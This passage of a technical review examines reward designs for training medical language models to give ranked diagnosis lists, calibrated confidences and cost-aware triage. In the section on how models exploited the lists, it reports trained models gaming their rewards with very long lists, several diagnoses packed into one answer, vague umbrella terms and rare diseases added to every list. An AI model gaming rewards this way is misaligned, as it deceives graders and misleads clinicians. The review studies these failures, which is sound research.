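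This cost seems to be avoidable. With Gemini as the judge, multiple-choice accuracy was 33.11% instead of 20.49%, and accuracy on single open-ended answers was 43.16%. Taveekitworachai and colleagues also trained on a mixture of multiple-choice and list questions:

| Training | List accuracy | Items per valid list | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice and lists, hit anywhere | 61.52% | 10.35 | 39.70% |
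| Multiple choice and lists, reciprocal rank | 57.34% | 4.92 | 40.01% |

The researchers conclude that mixing formats "is not particularly effective", which seems too harsh. With the hit-anywhere reward, mixed training did better than list training alone on both kinds of question, although it produced longer lists. With the reciprocal-rank reward, mixed training lowered list accuracy by about four points compared with list training alone, but it more than doubled multiple-choice accuracy and shortened the lists from 17 items to five.

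The researchers also trained the starting model to imitate 9,705 list answers from a larger model, but this worked less well than rewarding lists. The resulting model wrote short lists, averaging 2.52 items, that contained the keyed answer 48.91% of the time. However, it wrote lists even when asked for one answer, and it scored only 1.15% on open-ended questions that called for a single answer.

### Pathology cases with simulated tests

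Hua and colleagues trained a model of the same size for a task closer to a consultation. The model reads a patient's history and a description of a tissue sample, lists possible diagnoses, requests tests, and gives a final diagnosis after receiving the results. The 959 training cases came from a Chinese teaching website and a pathology journal. Only 287 had real test results, so a simulator based on DeepSeek-R1 supplied results for the rest.

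They tested the model on 110 English and 276 Chinese cases from other sources. Its first list contained the correct diagnosis in 64.8% of cases, compared with 62.4% for Qwen2.5-72B, which is about ten times its size, and 63.6% for QwQ-32B, which is about five times its size. The confidence intervals overlap, so it is safer to treat this as a tie. After the model received the patients' test results, its final diagnosis was correct in 38.2% of cases, well behind Qwen2.5-72B (45.0%) and QwQ-32B (48.2%).

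Hua and colleagues report list lengths only for their own trained models. If the larger models wrote shorter lists, some of the small model's success comes from having more guesses. They also don't report how the 7-billion-parameter model did before training. The closest comparison, a model of the same size trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, scored 49.6% on the first list and 30.1% on the final diagnosis.

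The comparison of rewards is more informative because it varies only the reward. Replacing the hit-anywhere reward with the mixed-temperature one shortened the lists by about two items, while list accuracy rose slightly and final accuracy rose by almost seven points. Penalizing longer lists therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy. However, the temperatures affect accuracy in ways the theory doesn't explain. Using a τ of 1.5 for all cases gave a final accuracy of only 31.6%, even though the best version used the same value for cases with test results.

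The scores also depend on the judge. On the English cases, 56.4% of the model's lists contained the correct diagnosis according to GPT-5, and 68.8% according to Qwen2.5-Max. The judge used in training was another Qwen model, so training might have favored answers that Qwen models accept. A human expert who marked 50 of the cases found the correct diagnosis in 68% of the lists.

### How models exploited the lists

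If a reward doesn't penalize list length, the most obvious way to exploit it is to produce very long lists. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues applied the hit-anywhere reward to four other starting models, the average list had more than 700 items. One of these models, Qwen3-4B, reached a list accuracy of 71.60%, and the researchers describe it as competitive with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 68.46%. But Qwen3-4B's lists averaged about 800 items, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 3.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a much higher mean reciprocal rank, at 58.85% compared with 40.60% for Qwen3-4B.

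The reward may not be the only cause of the long lists. Much of the length seems to come from repetition, which doesn't increase the reward, and the researchers suggest that the models had become less likely to produce the token that ends a reply. Even without list training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 186 items when told to reason before listing. A reward with no penalty for extra items doesn't discourage this tendency, because repeated items don't reduce the reward either.

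Other models put several answers where one belonged. The clearest case was a model that Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained to give one open-ended answer. The scoring program gave full reward if the text in the answer key appeared anywhere in the model's answer, so "reflux, coronary syndrome, embolism" would have earned 1 if any of the three was in the key. The model learned to write such answers, and it later did the same within single items of a list, which a rule that counts items would not detect.

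A vague answer, such as "heart or lung problem" in the chest-pain case, can also cover many diseases at once. When the researchers replaced their detailed instructions to the judge with a short version, the model began to write broad or grouped answers. Its training reward went up, but its list accuracy on the test, marked under the detailed rules, was 31.84%, compared with 60.90% for the model trained under those rules.

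Hua and colleagues saw vague categories too, and a strategy that depends on the mix of training cases. Their cases included some rare diseases, and the model learned to add the same rare diseases to every list. With their formula, an extra item near the bottom of a long list barely lowers the reward, and occasionally it is the diagnosis in the answer key.

### What the remedies achieved

Taveekitworachai and colleagues' detailed judging instructions contain 14 rules. Each position must hold exactly one answer, repeated synonyms are invalid, and so are broad terms such as "infection" unless they match the answer key precisely. The collapse under the short instructions is good evidence that such rules help. However, the reward then depends on a language model following long instructions correctly for every list.

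Hua and colleagues subtract 0.3 and give no credit for a correct diagnosis if the judge finds another in the list that plainly contradicts the case, such as testicular cancer in a patient with ovarian cancer. To catch vague answers, they show the judge the alternative diagnoses from the original case report. An item in the model's list that fits most of those alternatives is too broad to count. This is a clever check because a useful diagnosis should rule something out, but only 384 of the 959 training cases included these alternatives.

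They don't measure how much these penalties reduced the problem, and one of their examples suggests that it persisted. The patient had Kaposi sarcoma, a tumor of the blood vessels, on her eyelid. The trained model listed ten diagnoses, none of them Kaposi sarcoma, and eight began with "metastatic". One was metastatic lipoma, although lipomas are benign and don't spread. The model then asked for a general "PCR" test without naming a target, which a real laboratory would have needed to know. The simulator, which is given the true diagnosis, returned a positive result for the virus that causes Kaposi sarcoma, and the model got the final answer right.

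Judging also takes a lot of computation. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, the judging model occupied four of the eight processors for all 40 hours of training. A smaller judge nearly halved the computation needed for judging but made severe mistakes in counting positions, a serious problem when the reward depends on rank.

The most direct remedy is to penalize longer lists. Taveekitworachai and colleagues multiply the reciprocal-rank reward by 1 − λ(L − 1), with a minimum of 0, where L is the number of items and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The last column below shows the best list for the chest-pain patient under this reward.

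| λ | Items per valid list | List accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy | Best list in the chest-pain case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.71 | 54.95% | 12.93% | All four conditions |
| 0.1 | 1.52 | 36.02% | 37.73% | Two conditions |
| 0.3 | 1.16 | 28.64% | 33.52% | Reflux only |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 26.02% | 37.78% | Reflux only |

The model behaved much as the arithmetic predicts. With λ = 0.1, listing two conditions earns a reward of 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63, more than listing one (0.55) or three (0.587). With λ = 0.3, listing two earns only 0.49, so the model should stop at one, and in the experiment it nearly always did. Even the mildest penalty tested was too strong for the model to produce a useful differential diagnosis. It did restore accuracy on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because the model had gone back to giving single answers.

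This penalty also differs from a fixed penalty per item because it takes away a share of the reward. An extra item reduces the reward most when the list is likely to contain the answer, and not at all when the list misses. The model therefore has the least incentive to keep its list short when it is least likely to include the answer. With a fixed penalty, a list of ten wrong diagnoses would lose 0.80 at c = 0.08. Neither team tested a fixed penalty, so we don't know whether it would keep lists at a sensible length in practice.

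The row without a penalty appears to repeat the reciprocal-rank training from the main experiment, but the lists averaged 4.71 items instead of 16.97, and list accuracy was 54.95% instead of 61.60%. If two such similar runs can differ this much, small differences between rewards are weak evidence that one reward is better than another.

### What a rank leaves out

The list "reflux, coronary syndrome, embolism, dissection" is correctly ordered for the chest-pain patient. It would also be correct for a patient whose probabilities were 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 (the last three could go in any order), and for another whose probabilities were 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. A doctor might send the first of these two patients home and would urgently investigate the second, but the model's reply is the same for both. Taveekitworachai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest combining ranked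 lists with methods that train stated confidence.

The omission matters more because readers tend to follow the top item, as the radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues often did. If reflux ranked first with a probability of 0.28, readers could not tell from the list that the other three conditions were almost as likely.

A penalty for each listed diagnosis would recover a little of this information. If a model had learned the best policy for c = 0.08, a doctor could infer that it gave every listed condition at least an 8% chance and every omitted one less. But the probability of coronary syndrome could still be anywhere from 8% to 50%, so the doctor would have to ask for the number.

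## Rewarding sets when several answers are acceptable

A model can supply the probabilities that a ranked list leaves out by stating its confidence in each item. The correct total for those confidences depends on whether more than one item can be right. The patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen probably has either appendicitis or a kidney stone, not both, but a blood count and a urinalysis are both suitable tests.

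### When confidences may add up to more than one

The sum of a model's honest confidences is its expected number of correct answers. If it gives the blood count a 0.95 chance of being suitable and the urinalysis 0.90, the expected number of suitable tests is 1.85, which is consistent because both tests can be suitable. If only one diagnosis can be true, the confidences should add up to at most 1. They can add up to less, as in the chest-pain case, where the confidences for the three most likely conditions add up to 0.95 and the remaining 0.05 is the chance of aortic dissection.

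Limiting the sum of the probabilities to 1 assumes that the patient has only one of the listed conditions, but many patients have more. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on simulated patients with up to four conditions at once. For a patient with more than one condition, a model could reasonably state 0.9 for pneumonia and 0.8 for anaemia.

The distinction also affects the chance that a list contains at least one correct answer. For rival diagnoses, that chance is the sum of the confidences, which is 0.95 in the chest-pain case. For answers that are right or wrong independently, it is 1 minus the product of their chances of being wrong. Applying that formula to the chest-pain case would give 1 − 0.45 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.72, which is far too low because the diagnoses are rivals.

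### Paying for each correct answer

Puri and colleagues call their method Multi-Answer RL, and the ICML machine-learning conference lists it under the title *Escaping the Mode*. The model must give exactly K different answers, and it earns 1 for each one in the reference set. In the version with confidences, it also loses the average Brier penalty:

reward = number of correct answers − average of (confidence − correctness)²

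With K = 1, this is RLCR. With K = 3, the expected rewards in the chest-pain case, where only one diagnosis is correct, are:

| Reply | Expected correct answers | Average penalty | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux 0.55, coronary syndrome 0.30, embolism 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| The same three, at one third each | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| The same three, at 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
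| Reflux 0.55, embolism 0.10, dissection 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.57 |

An answer that has probability p of being correct and is listed with confidence p adds p − p(1 − p)/K to the expected reward. This amount rises with p, so the model earns the highest expected reward by listing the K most likely answers with honest confidences.

However, the formula adds up the correct answers but averages the penalties. Overstating the confidence in reflux by 0.4 lowers the reward by 0.16 under RLCR but by only 0.053 here, and it would lower it by 0.016 in a list of ten. Adding up the penalties would restore their full size without changing the best list, because each answer would then contribute p² to the expected reward.

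The fixed K stops a model from earning more by writing longer lists, and a reply with repeated answers earns nothing. But the model must still list three diagnoses even when one is obvious. The confidences make this less of a problem, since the model can give an absurd diagnosis a confidence of 0 without a penalty, and the doctor can ignore it.

### Results on DDXPlus

Puri and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3 on the DDXPlus cases they had used for single-answer training. The table compares the two models' results.

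| Training and request | Coverage | Top-1 accuracy | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers, asked three times for one | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| Single answers, asked for a list of three | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
| Sets of three | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| Sets of three with confidences | 0.77 | 0.43 | 510 |

Training on sets gave the best coverage, but the first diagnosis was correct less often than under single-answer training (0.42 against 0.50). This drop may come from asking for a list rather than from the set reward, because the single-answer model's accuracy fell to the same 0.42 when the researchers asked it for one. Most of the reduction in tokens also comes from asking for a list. Prompting the single-answer model for several answers raised coverage from 0.62 to 0.67 and cut the tokens by 40%, so Puri and colleagues overstate their case when they write on their project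 page that such prompting "doesn't work".

A coverage of 0.79 is hard to judge because of the earlier doubt about the paper's formula. If it means that 79% of the listed diagnoses were correct, the second and third must have been correct about 97% of the time, since the first was correct only 42% of the time. That is implausible for a model that tends to put its best answer first. The figure is more likely to be the average number of correct diagnoses in a list of three, as it evidently is in the HotpotQA results. In that case, most of the listed diagnoses are wrong. Alternatively, the researchers may have marked the first diagnosis more strictly than the rest.

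Adding the confidence term clearly improved calibration. Set ECE, the gap between the stated chance that a list contains at least one correct answer and how often it does, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The ECE of the first diagnosis fell from 0.16 to 0.01. The Brier score over all listed diagnoses improved only from 0.19 to 0.18, so the confidences probably became little better at distinguishing correct diagnoses from incorrect ones.

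One of the paper's examples shows a problem that isn't visible in these averages. For a 61-year-old man who was coughing up blood, the trained model gave confidences of 0.45 for pulmonary embolism, 0.35 for pneumonia and 0.20 for tuberculosis. The reference list had nine conditions, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. The reward counted every listed condition as correct, but the model's confidences added up to exactly 1, as if only one condition could be correct.

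### Why calibration failed on HotpotQA

Each HotpotQA question has one correct answer, so the researchers withheld the reward for correct formatting from any reply whose confidences added up to more than 1. This rule is correct when only one answer can be right, and it allows totals well below 1. The model's three answers included the correct one for 27% of the questions, so well-calibrated confidences would have added up to about 0.27 on average.

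Instead, the model tended to give confidences that added up to 1. The ECE of its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the RLCR model that gave one answer. Puri and colleagues attribute this tendency to a habit that the model had before reinforcement learning and kept because it didn't explore enough alternatives during training. The model can't always have followed this habit if both figures come from the same questions, because a set ECE of 0.44 would then mean that the confidences added up to no more than 0.71 on average.

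The averaged penalty may have made the model's habit of making its confidences add up to 1 harder to break. If the honest confidences are 0.19, 0.04 and 0.04, stating 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 instead lowers the expected reward by only about 0.07. One possible remedy, which the researchers did not test, is to have the model also state a confidence in "none of these". Honest confidences should then add up to 1, so the habit would do no harm.

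The same habit would hide aortic dissection in the chest-pain case. Scaling up the probabilities of the three most likely conditions so they total 1 gives 0.58, 0.32 and 0.11 after rounding. Each number changes only slightly, but the doctor can no longer see the 5% chance that the patient has something else.

### Where the DDXPlus lists come from

A set-valued reward needs a list of acceptable answers, and in *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) those lists came from a commercial rule-based system rather than from doctors. The dataset covers about 1.3 million artificial patients and 49 diseases. For each patient, a program chose an age, a sex and one disease, then drew symptoms and medical history using rates compiled from more than 20,000 medical papers. The researchers gave all these findings to the rule-based system, which returned a scored list of diagnoses. They then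 rescaled the scores to add up to 1 and discarded any patient whose true disease was missing from the list.

Each patient therefore has exactly one of the listed diseases. Puri and colleagues describe DDXPlus as a task where several diagnoses may be correct at once, but that is true only if "correct" means worth considering. Their reward also ignores the scores, so a condition with a score of 0.06 counts as much as one with 0.26.

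In one of the dataset's own examples, a 79-year-old woman has chest pain from a collapsed lung. The list gives unstable angina 0.262, stable angina 0.201 and a possible heart attack 0.160, followed by three other conditions, and puts the collapsed lung last at 0.060. A model that answered with the first three would earn full marks for coverage, even though all three are forms of coronary heart disease and she has none of them. A doctor who reviewed the case still found the list useful, because it would prompt questions about her heart that any clinician should ask.

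The scores may also be poor estimates of probability. The rule-based system ranked the true disease first for just over 70% of patients. Fansi Tchango and colleagues trained two older, specialised models to predict the true disease, and these ranked it first for 97% and 99%. The artificial symptoms evidently identify the disease much better than the lists suggest. The researchers had raised the rates of very rare diseases to a minimum of 10% and removed conditions outside the 49, which had accounted for about a tenth of the total score on average.

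The same experiment gives early evidence that the training target matters. The models trained on the true disease recovered 22% of the conditions on the reference lists. When the researchers trained one of them on the lists instead, it recovered 85%, and 88% of the conditions it named were on the lists.

### Marking MedQA again

Doctors can also add acceptable answers to an existing exam. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), a report on Google's medical models, raters re-examined MedQA questions. They could choose several options and flagged missing information and possible errors in the answer key. Raters usually agreed about such errors, but less often on questions Google's model had got wrong. Some of a model's apparent mistakes may therefore be on questions where the key is open to dispute.

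Taveekitworachai and colleagues used these ratings to re-mark the lists from their best list-writing model. Of 1,149 lists, 233 contained the keyed answer. Another 43, marked wrong at first, contained an answer that the raters accepted, which raised the share of acceptable lists from 20% to 24%. The true share is probably higher, because the program accepted only matching text.

Of the 233 lists that contained the keyed answer, 133 contained every acceptable answer, but 78 of those 133 were for questions with only one acceptable answer. If the keyed answer always counts as acceptable, the other 155 of the 233 questions had at least two acceptable answers, and the model listed all of them for 55, or about 35%.

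The researchers conclude that the model may be able to produce valid answers but fail to choose the one the benchmark counts as correct. The 43 lists support this, but they make up less than 5% of the lists initially marked wrong. On this evidence, scoring against a single answer accounts for only a small part of the model's errors on MedQA.

### Full marks or part marks

Some exam questions ask for all correct options. Unilaw-R1's reward requires the exact combination. *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* (2025) uses a more lenient rule that gives 1 for the exact set, 0.2 for an incomplete set with no wrong options, and 0 for anything else. A third possibility is the Jaccard score, which is the number of options in both the answer and the key divided by the number in either.

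Suppose a model is certain that the key includes the blood count, and gives the urinalysis a 0.6 chance of being there too. The expected rewards are:

| Reward | Blood count only | Both tests | Chance needed to add urinalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 for an incomplete set | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Jaccard score | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 for each correct option | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0 |

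The first three rewards have similar thresholds, so part marks hardly change the best answer here. They help mainly during training. If all eight attempts at a hard question miss the exact set, the first reward gives GRPO no training signal, but part marks can still separate better attempts from worse ones.

Partial credit can also favor giving a single answer over attempting the full set. Suppose a question has four correct options, and an attempt to list them all has a 15% chance of being exactly right and otherwise includes a wrong option. If an exact match scores 1, an incomplete set with no wrong options scores 0.2, and any set with a wrong option scores 0, the attempt scores 0.15 on average. Naming only the surest option, with a 95% chance of being correct, scores 0.19 on average.

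The reward in the last row has the opposite fault, because adding an option never lowers the score. Zhu and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained ConRub-Med on checklists. A version that only added credit earned a higher training reward than one that also subtracted credit for incorrect content (about 0.79 against 0.75), but it scored lower on medical tests (49.3 against 51.5) and wrote longer answers.

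The choice of score also changes how good a model looks. Kesmen and colleagues tested models on DDXPlus-based patients who had one to four conditions. When given the full patient record, GPT-5.6 and Gemini-3.8-Flash had almost the same Jaccard score (0.46 and 0.47), but GPT-5.6 found the exact set of conditions for 11% of patients and Gemini for 26%. When the models had to question the patient themselves, none of the six tested found the exact set in more than 10% of cases. They tended to settle on the condition suggested by the first symptoms, and further questioning mostly added wrong diagnoses.

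The training algorithm can cause problems even when the reward is well designed. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware Reshaping of Reinforcement Signals for Multi-Answer Reasoning*, argue that the usual scaling of rewards within a group gives too much weight to a few early successes and suppresses other valid answers. They adjust the scaling according to how uncertain the model is about each token, and report that the model more often gives the exact set of correct answers on two collections of multi-answer questions, neither of which is specifically medical or legal.

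### Letting the case decide the length

Conformal prediction is a method for setting the length of a list of answers after training. The developer picks a target, such as including the correct answer 90% of the time, and uses questions with known answers to find a score cut-off that meets it.

Suppose the developer has records of 99 past patients. For each, the program computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a high score means the model thought that diagnosis unlikely. The program then takes the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.92, the list for a new patient includes every condition with a probability of at least 0.08. The chest-pain patient's list would be reflux, coronary syndrome and embolism, the same as with a fixed penalty of 0.08 per item, but here the cut-off comes from the 90% target and the past patients' scores. If new patients resemble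 the past ones, the lists will include the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time on average, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) applies this method to medical multiple-choice questions, with a 90% target and 30% of the questions set aside to find the cut-off. It uses the size of the resulting set to measure the model's uncertainty. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that sets grow as the target rises and better models need smaller sets for the same target.

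Overconfidence can make the lists useless, even though the guarantee still holds. Suppose a reasoning model always gives its chosen answer a probability above 0.99 and is right 80% of the time. About 20 of the 99 past patients then have scores above 0.99, and the 90th smallest score is one of them. The cut-off therefore falls below 0.01, so the list may have to include almost every option.

A doctor may also have no use for a list of fifteen diagnoses. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Backward Conformal Prediction*, reverse the procedure by limiting the list's size and estimating how often such lists will include the truth. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) likewise proposes lists of a chosen size, with medical diagnosis as its motivating example. With a limit of three, the chest-pain patient's list has a 0.95 chance of including the true condition. For a patient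 whose four possible conditions have probabilities of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, the chance is only 0.78, so three diagnoses are not enough.

These methods need no new reward, so a developer can add them to a model trained on single answers. But they guarantee only that the list includes the answer in the key at a set rate, averaged over all patients. If every patient were like the one with chest pain, lists that always left out aortic dissection would still meet a 90% target.

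## Unequal costs of error and diagnoses that must not be missed

Aortic dissection is a can't-miss diagnosis, meaning that doctors must consider it even when it is unlikely, because missing it does severe harm. A single-answer reward gives the same score for missing a dissection as for missing reflux. Developers can weight the reward by harm, but this can distort the model's answers and stated confidence. It is often better to train the model to give honest probabilities, then account for the harm of each error when using them, though the model must still learn to consider dangerous diagnoses.

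### When a 5% chance is enough

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should act on it. Suppose treatment gives a patient who has the disease a net benefit B, and does a patient who doesn't have it a net harm H. If the probability of disease is p, treating is better on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means

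p > H / (H + B)

A safe and effective treatment therefore has a low threshold. When a test is available, there are two thresholds. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests first between the two.

In the chest-pain case, suppose that missing a dissection means a loss of 100 and a scan means a loss of 2, counting its risks, delay and expense. Skipping the scan has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is more than 2, so the scan is justified even though dissection is the least likely of the four conditions. The formula gives the same result. The scan benefits a patient with a dissection by a net 98 and harms any other patient by 2, so the threshold is 2/(2 + 98) = 0.02, which is below the 0.05 probability of dissection.

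This assumes that the scan always finds a dissection and that treatment then prevents the whole loss. If treatment prevented only half of it, the expected saving would be 2.5 and the scan would barely be worthwhile.

### What disease weights do to a single answer

The most direct way to put costs into training is to multiply the single-answer reward by a weight for the keyed disease. Here are the expected rewards for the chest-pain patient:

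| Answer | Probability | Weight | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 0.30 | 5 | **1.50** |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Aortic dissection | 0.05 | 20 | 1.00 |

The model now scores best by answering "coronary syndrome" for every such patient, so it no longer reports the most likely condition and still never mentions dissection. With a weight above 30 for dissection, it would score best by answering "dissection" every time, even though that would be wrong for 95% of these patients. A single answer can't both report the most likely condition and warn about the others.

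The weights can also distort the model's stated confidence. If a developer multiplies RLCR's confidence penalty by the same weights, the expected penalty for the answer "reflux" is 0.55(1 − q)² + 3.0q², where q is the stated confidence and 3.0 is the sum of the other three conditions' weighted probabilities. This is lowest at q = 0.55/3.55, or about 0.15, far below the true probability of 0.55. A doctor who applied her own weights for errors to such numbers would count the danger twice. Showing the model dangerous cases more often than they occur has the same effect, unless someone corrects the probabilities afterwards.

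In the standard form of GRPO, the weights on a single-answer reward may have no effect. All attempts at a question share one keyed answer, so every match earns 20 on a dissection case and 1 on a reflux case. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is also 20 times as large on the dissection case, and this cancels the weight. For the weights to have an effect, a developer has to leave out the division or change how often each disease appears in training.

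### Models trained to avoid missed emergencies

Few published medical language models have been trained with explicitly unequal penalties for different errors, and results that cover both missed emergencies and false alarms are even rarer. Most of the evidence concerns triage, or deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent.

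*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on interviews with simulated patients. The reward scored diagnosis, management and communication, with large penalties for safety failures. The researchers tested the model on 256 scenarios built to provoke unsafe behavior, such as a patient hiding a crisis behind a harmless complaint. After training, under-triage fell from 30.5% to 12.9%, missed warning signs from 10.9% to 6.2%, and unsafe treatment recommendations from 6.2% to 0.8%.

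None of these three rates counts false alarms, so a model that sent everyone to an emergency department would score perfectly on under-triage. A separate part of the study, in which psychiatrists played the patients, offers some reassurance. Other psychiatrists judged that the trained and untrained models avoided inappropriate tests equally often, in 83.3% of consultations. The trained model took much longer, with a median of 60 turns compared with 8 for the untrained model. The experiment compared the whole training program with none, so it can't show how much the safety penalties contributed.

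*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* shows how a reward with explicit costs can still fail the patients in most danger. A model with 4 billion parameters questioned simulated patients and then chose an action. The reward depended on the action and the patient's true condition, with 0.03 subtracted for each question. In one emergency, asking four questions and starting emergency treatment earned 0.83, while asking one question and admitting the patient earned 0.17.

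GRPO training raised the average reward on the diagnostic task from 0.251 to 0.285 but lowered it on high-risk patients from 0.160 to 0.098. The model learned to ask fewer questions, 1.8 per patient instead of 2.5, whereas the best possible policy asks about 3.9. Only two of the 60 test patients were high-risk, so the result for that group is better read as an illustration than as a reliable estimate.

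The same thing happened on a task about refilling prescriptions, where seven of the 60 patients were high-risk. The model had first learned a careful procedure by imitation. GRPO then raised its average reward from 0.318 to 0.431, while its reward on high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032. Asking 1.5 fewer questions per patient added 0.045 to the average reward, whereas the worse results on high-risk patients lowered it by only about 0.019. A developer who finds this result unacceptable despite the higher average has set the penalty for failing high-risk patients too low, or the penalty for asking a question too high.

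Other rewards penalize some kinds of error more than others without setting a separate penalty for each disease. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) lowers the reward more for a missed condition than for an unsupported one. This discourages omissions in general, but it doesn't penalize a missed dissection more than missed reflux. *Doctor-R1* (2025) gives a large negative reward for any violation of safety, reasoning or accuracy, which overrides the rest of the score for that turn. This prevents a pleasant manner from making up for dangerous advice, but it provides no way to weigh a small chance of great harm against a high chance of minor harm.

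The clearest figures on both kinds of error come from a classifier that learned from labeled cases without reinforcement learning. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Triage*, trained it to assign one of five urgency levels, using a dataset of 418,100 emergency department visits. They varied how much more an under-triage error cost than an over-triage error of the same size:

| Cost of under-triage relative to over-triage | Under-triage | Over-triage |
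|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 18.5% |

Penalizing under-triage more heavily than over-triage during training clearly reduced under-triage, at first with a smaller increase in over-triage. Raising the ratio of the two penalties from 1 to 3 avoided 3.4 cases of under-triage per 100 patients and added 2.5 of over-triage. Raising it from 3 to 5 avoided another 1.6 and added 3.4. A second dataset showed the same pattern. Excluding the 20% of patients with the least certain predictions had a larger effect, leaving under-triage at 4.7% among the rest, but someone still has to assess the excluded patients.

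Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often a model underestimates the urgency of a case. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had the lowest under-triage rate, 5.3%, but not the best overall score. *Guideline-as-Oracle* (2026), on telephone triage for eye problems, found that the number of emergencies sent to routine care varied widely among models with similar overall agreement, and even between two training runs with the same recipe.

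### A separate field for dangers

A model could keep its list ranked by likelihood and name the dangerous conditions in a separate field. The doctor in the chest-pain case would still see reflux first, with a warning about dissection beside it.

A developer could score the field by adding each listed condition's weight if the patient has it and subtracting a fixed penalty c for each condition listed. A condition then belongs in the field when its probability times its weight is above c. With the earlier weights and a penalty of 0.4, the field would contain coronary syndrome (1.50), dissection (1.00) and embolism (0.50). Dissection had dropped off the ranked list under the uniform penalty. Reflux would also qualify for the field at 0.55, so the developer would need to restrict the field to conditions doctors have marked as dangerous. A condition with a weight of 20 but a probability of 0.01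 would score 0.20 and stay out.

None of the training experiments above compared such a field with an ordinary list. *MedConsultBench* (2026) comes closest, with a test score that gives a model credit for each of the patient's diagnoses according to its severity and its position in the list, then divides the total by the score of an ideal list. For a patient with one diagnosis, the severity weight appears in both scores and cancels, so putting a dissection second scores the same as putting reflux second. Averaging the weighted scores over patients before dividing would keep the difference.

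Listing a dangerous diagnosis also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) ran one patient-facing triage tool 20 times on a case of meningitis, an infection around the brain that can kill within hours. The tool listed meningitis as a possible diagnosis in 14 runs, yet the urgency it assigned was two levels too low. A can't-miss field should therefore include an action for each condition, such as "dissection: scan the chest now", and the reward for that field should also depend on the action.

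### Leaving the costs to the clinician

A third design trains the model to report honest probabilities and leaves the costs to the hospital or the doctor. For the chest-pain patient, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | What the doctor sees | What to do if scans become cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in a single-answer reward | "Coronary syndrome" | Train again |
| Ranked list with a can't-miss field | Reflux first, and a warning about three dangers | Train again with a new charge |
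| Probabilities, with costs applied later | 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, and a rule that says to scan above 0.02 | Change the 0.02 |

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for separating probabilities from costs. It starts from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service. In that test, the service recognised only 48% of emergencies and told some patients with life-threatening conditions to see a doctor within a day or two. It also sent about 10% of other patients to an emergency department.

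Yamin and colleagues gave several models the same written cases. They asked for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation. They compared the two answers to infer how much weight each model gave to a missed emergency relative to a needless referral. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, for example, the model should refer anyone with more than a 1/11 chance of needing emergency care.

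The models ranked patients by risk very accurately, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. Yamin and colleagues then told GPT-5-mini, the model the service reportedly uses, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral. The share of emergencies it recognised rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. They conclude that much of the service's failure came from its priorities rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

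That conclusion needs some qualification. Moving a threshold normally adds some needless referrals, so the instruction may also have made the model's decisions more consistent with its own estimates. Without instruction, the models already leaned towards avoiding missed emergencies, so a missing instruction can't fully explain why the service did the opposite. The service's own hidden instructions may have contributed. The 64 emergencies in the main analysis seem to be versions of only four cases, because the test presented each case in 16 variations. On a larger set with a broader definition of emergency, the ranking was somewhat less accurate (0.88 to 0.94), and the same instruction increased the share of recognised emergencies by roughly 30%.

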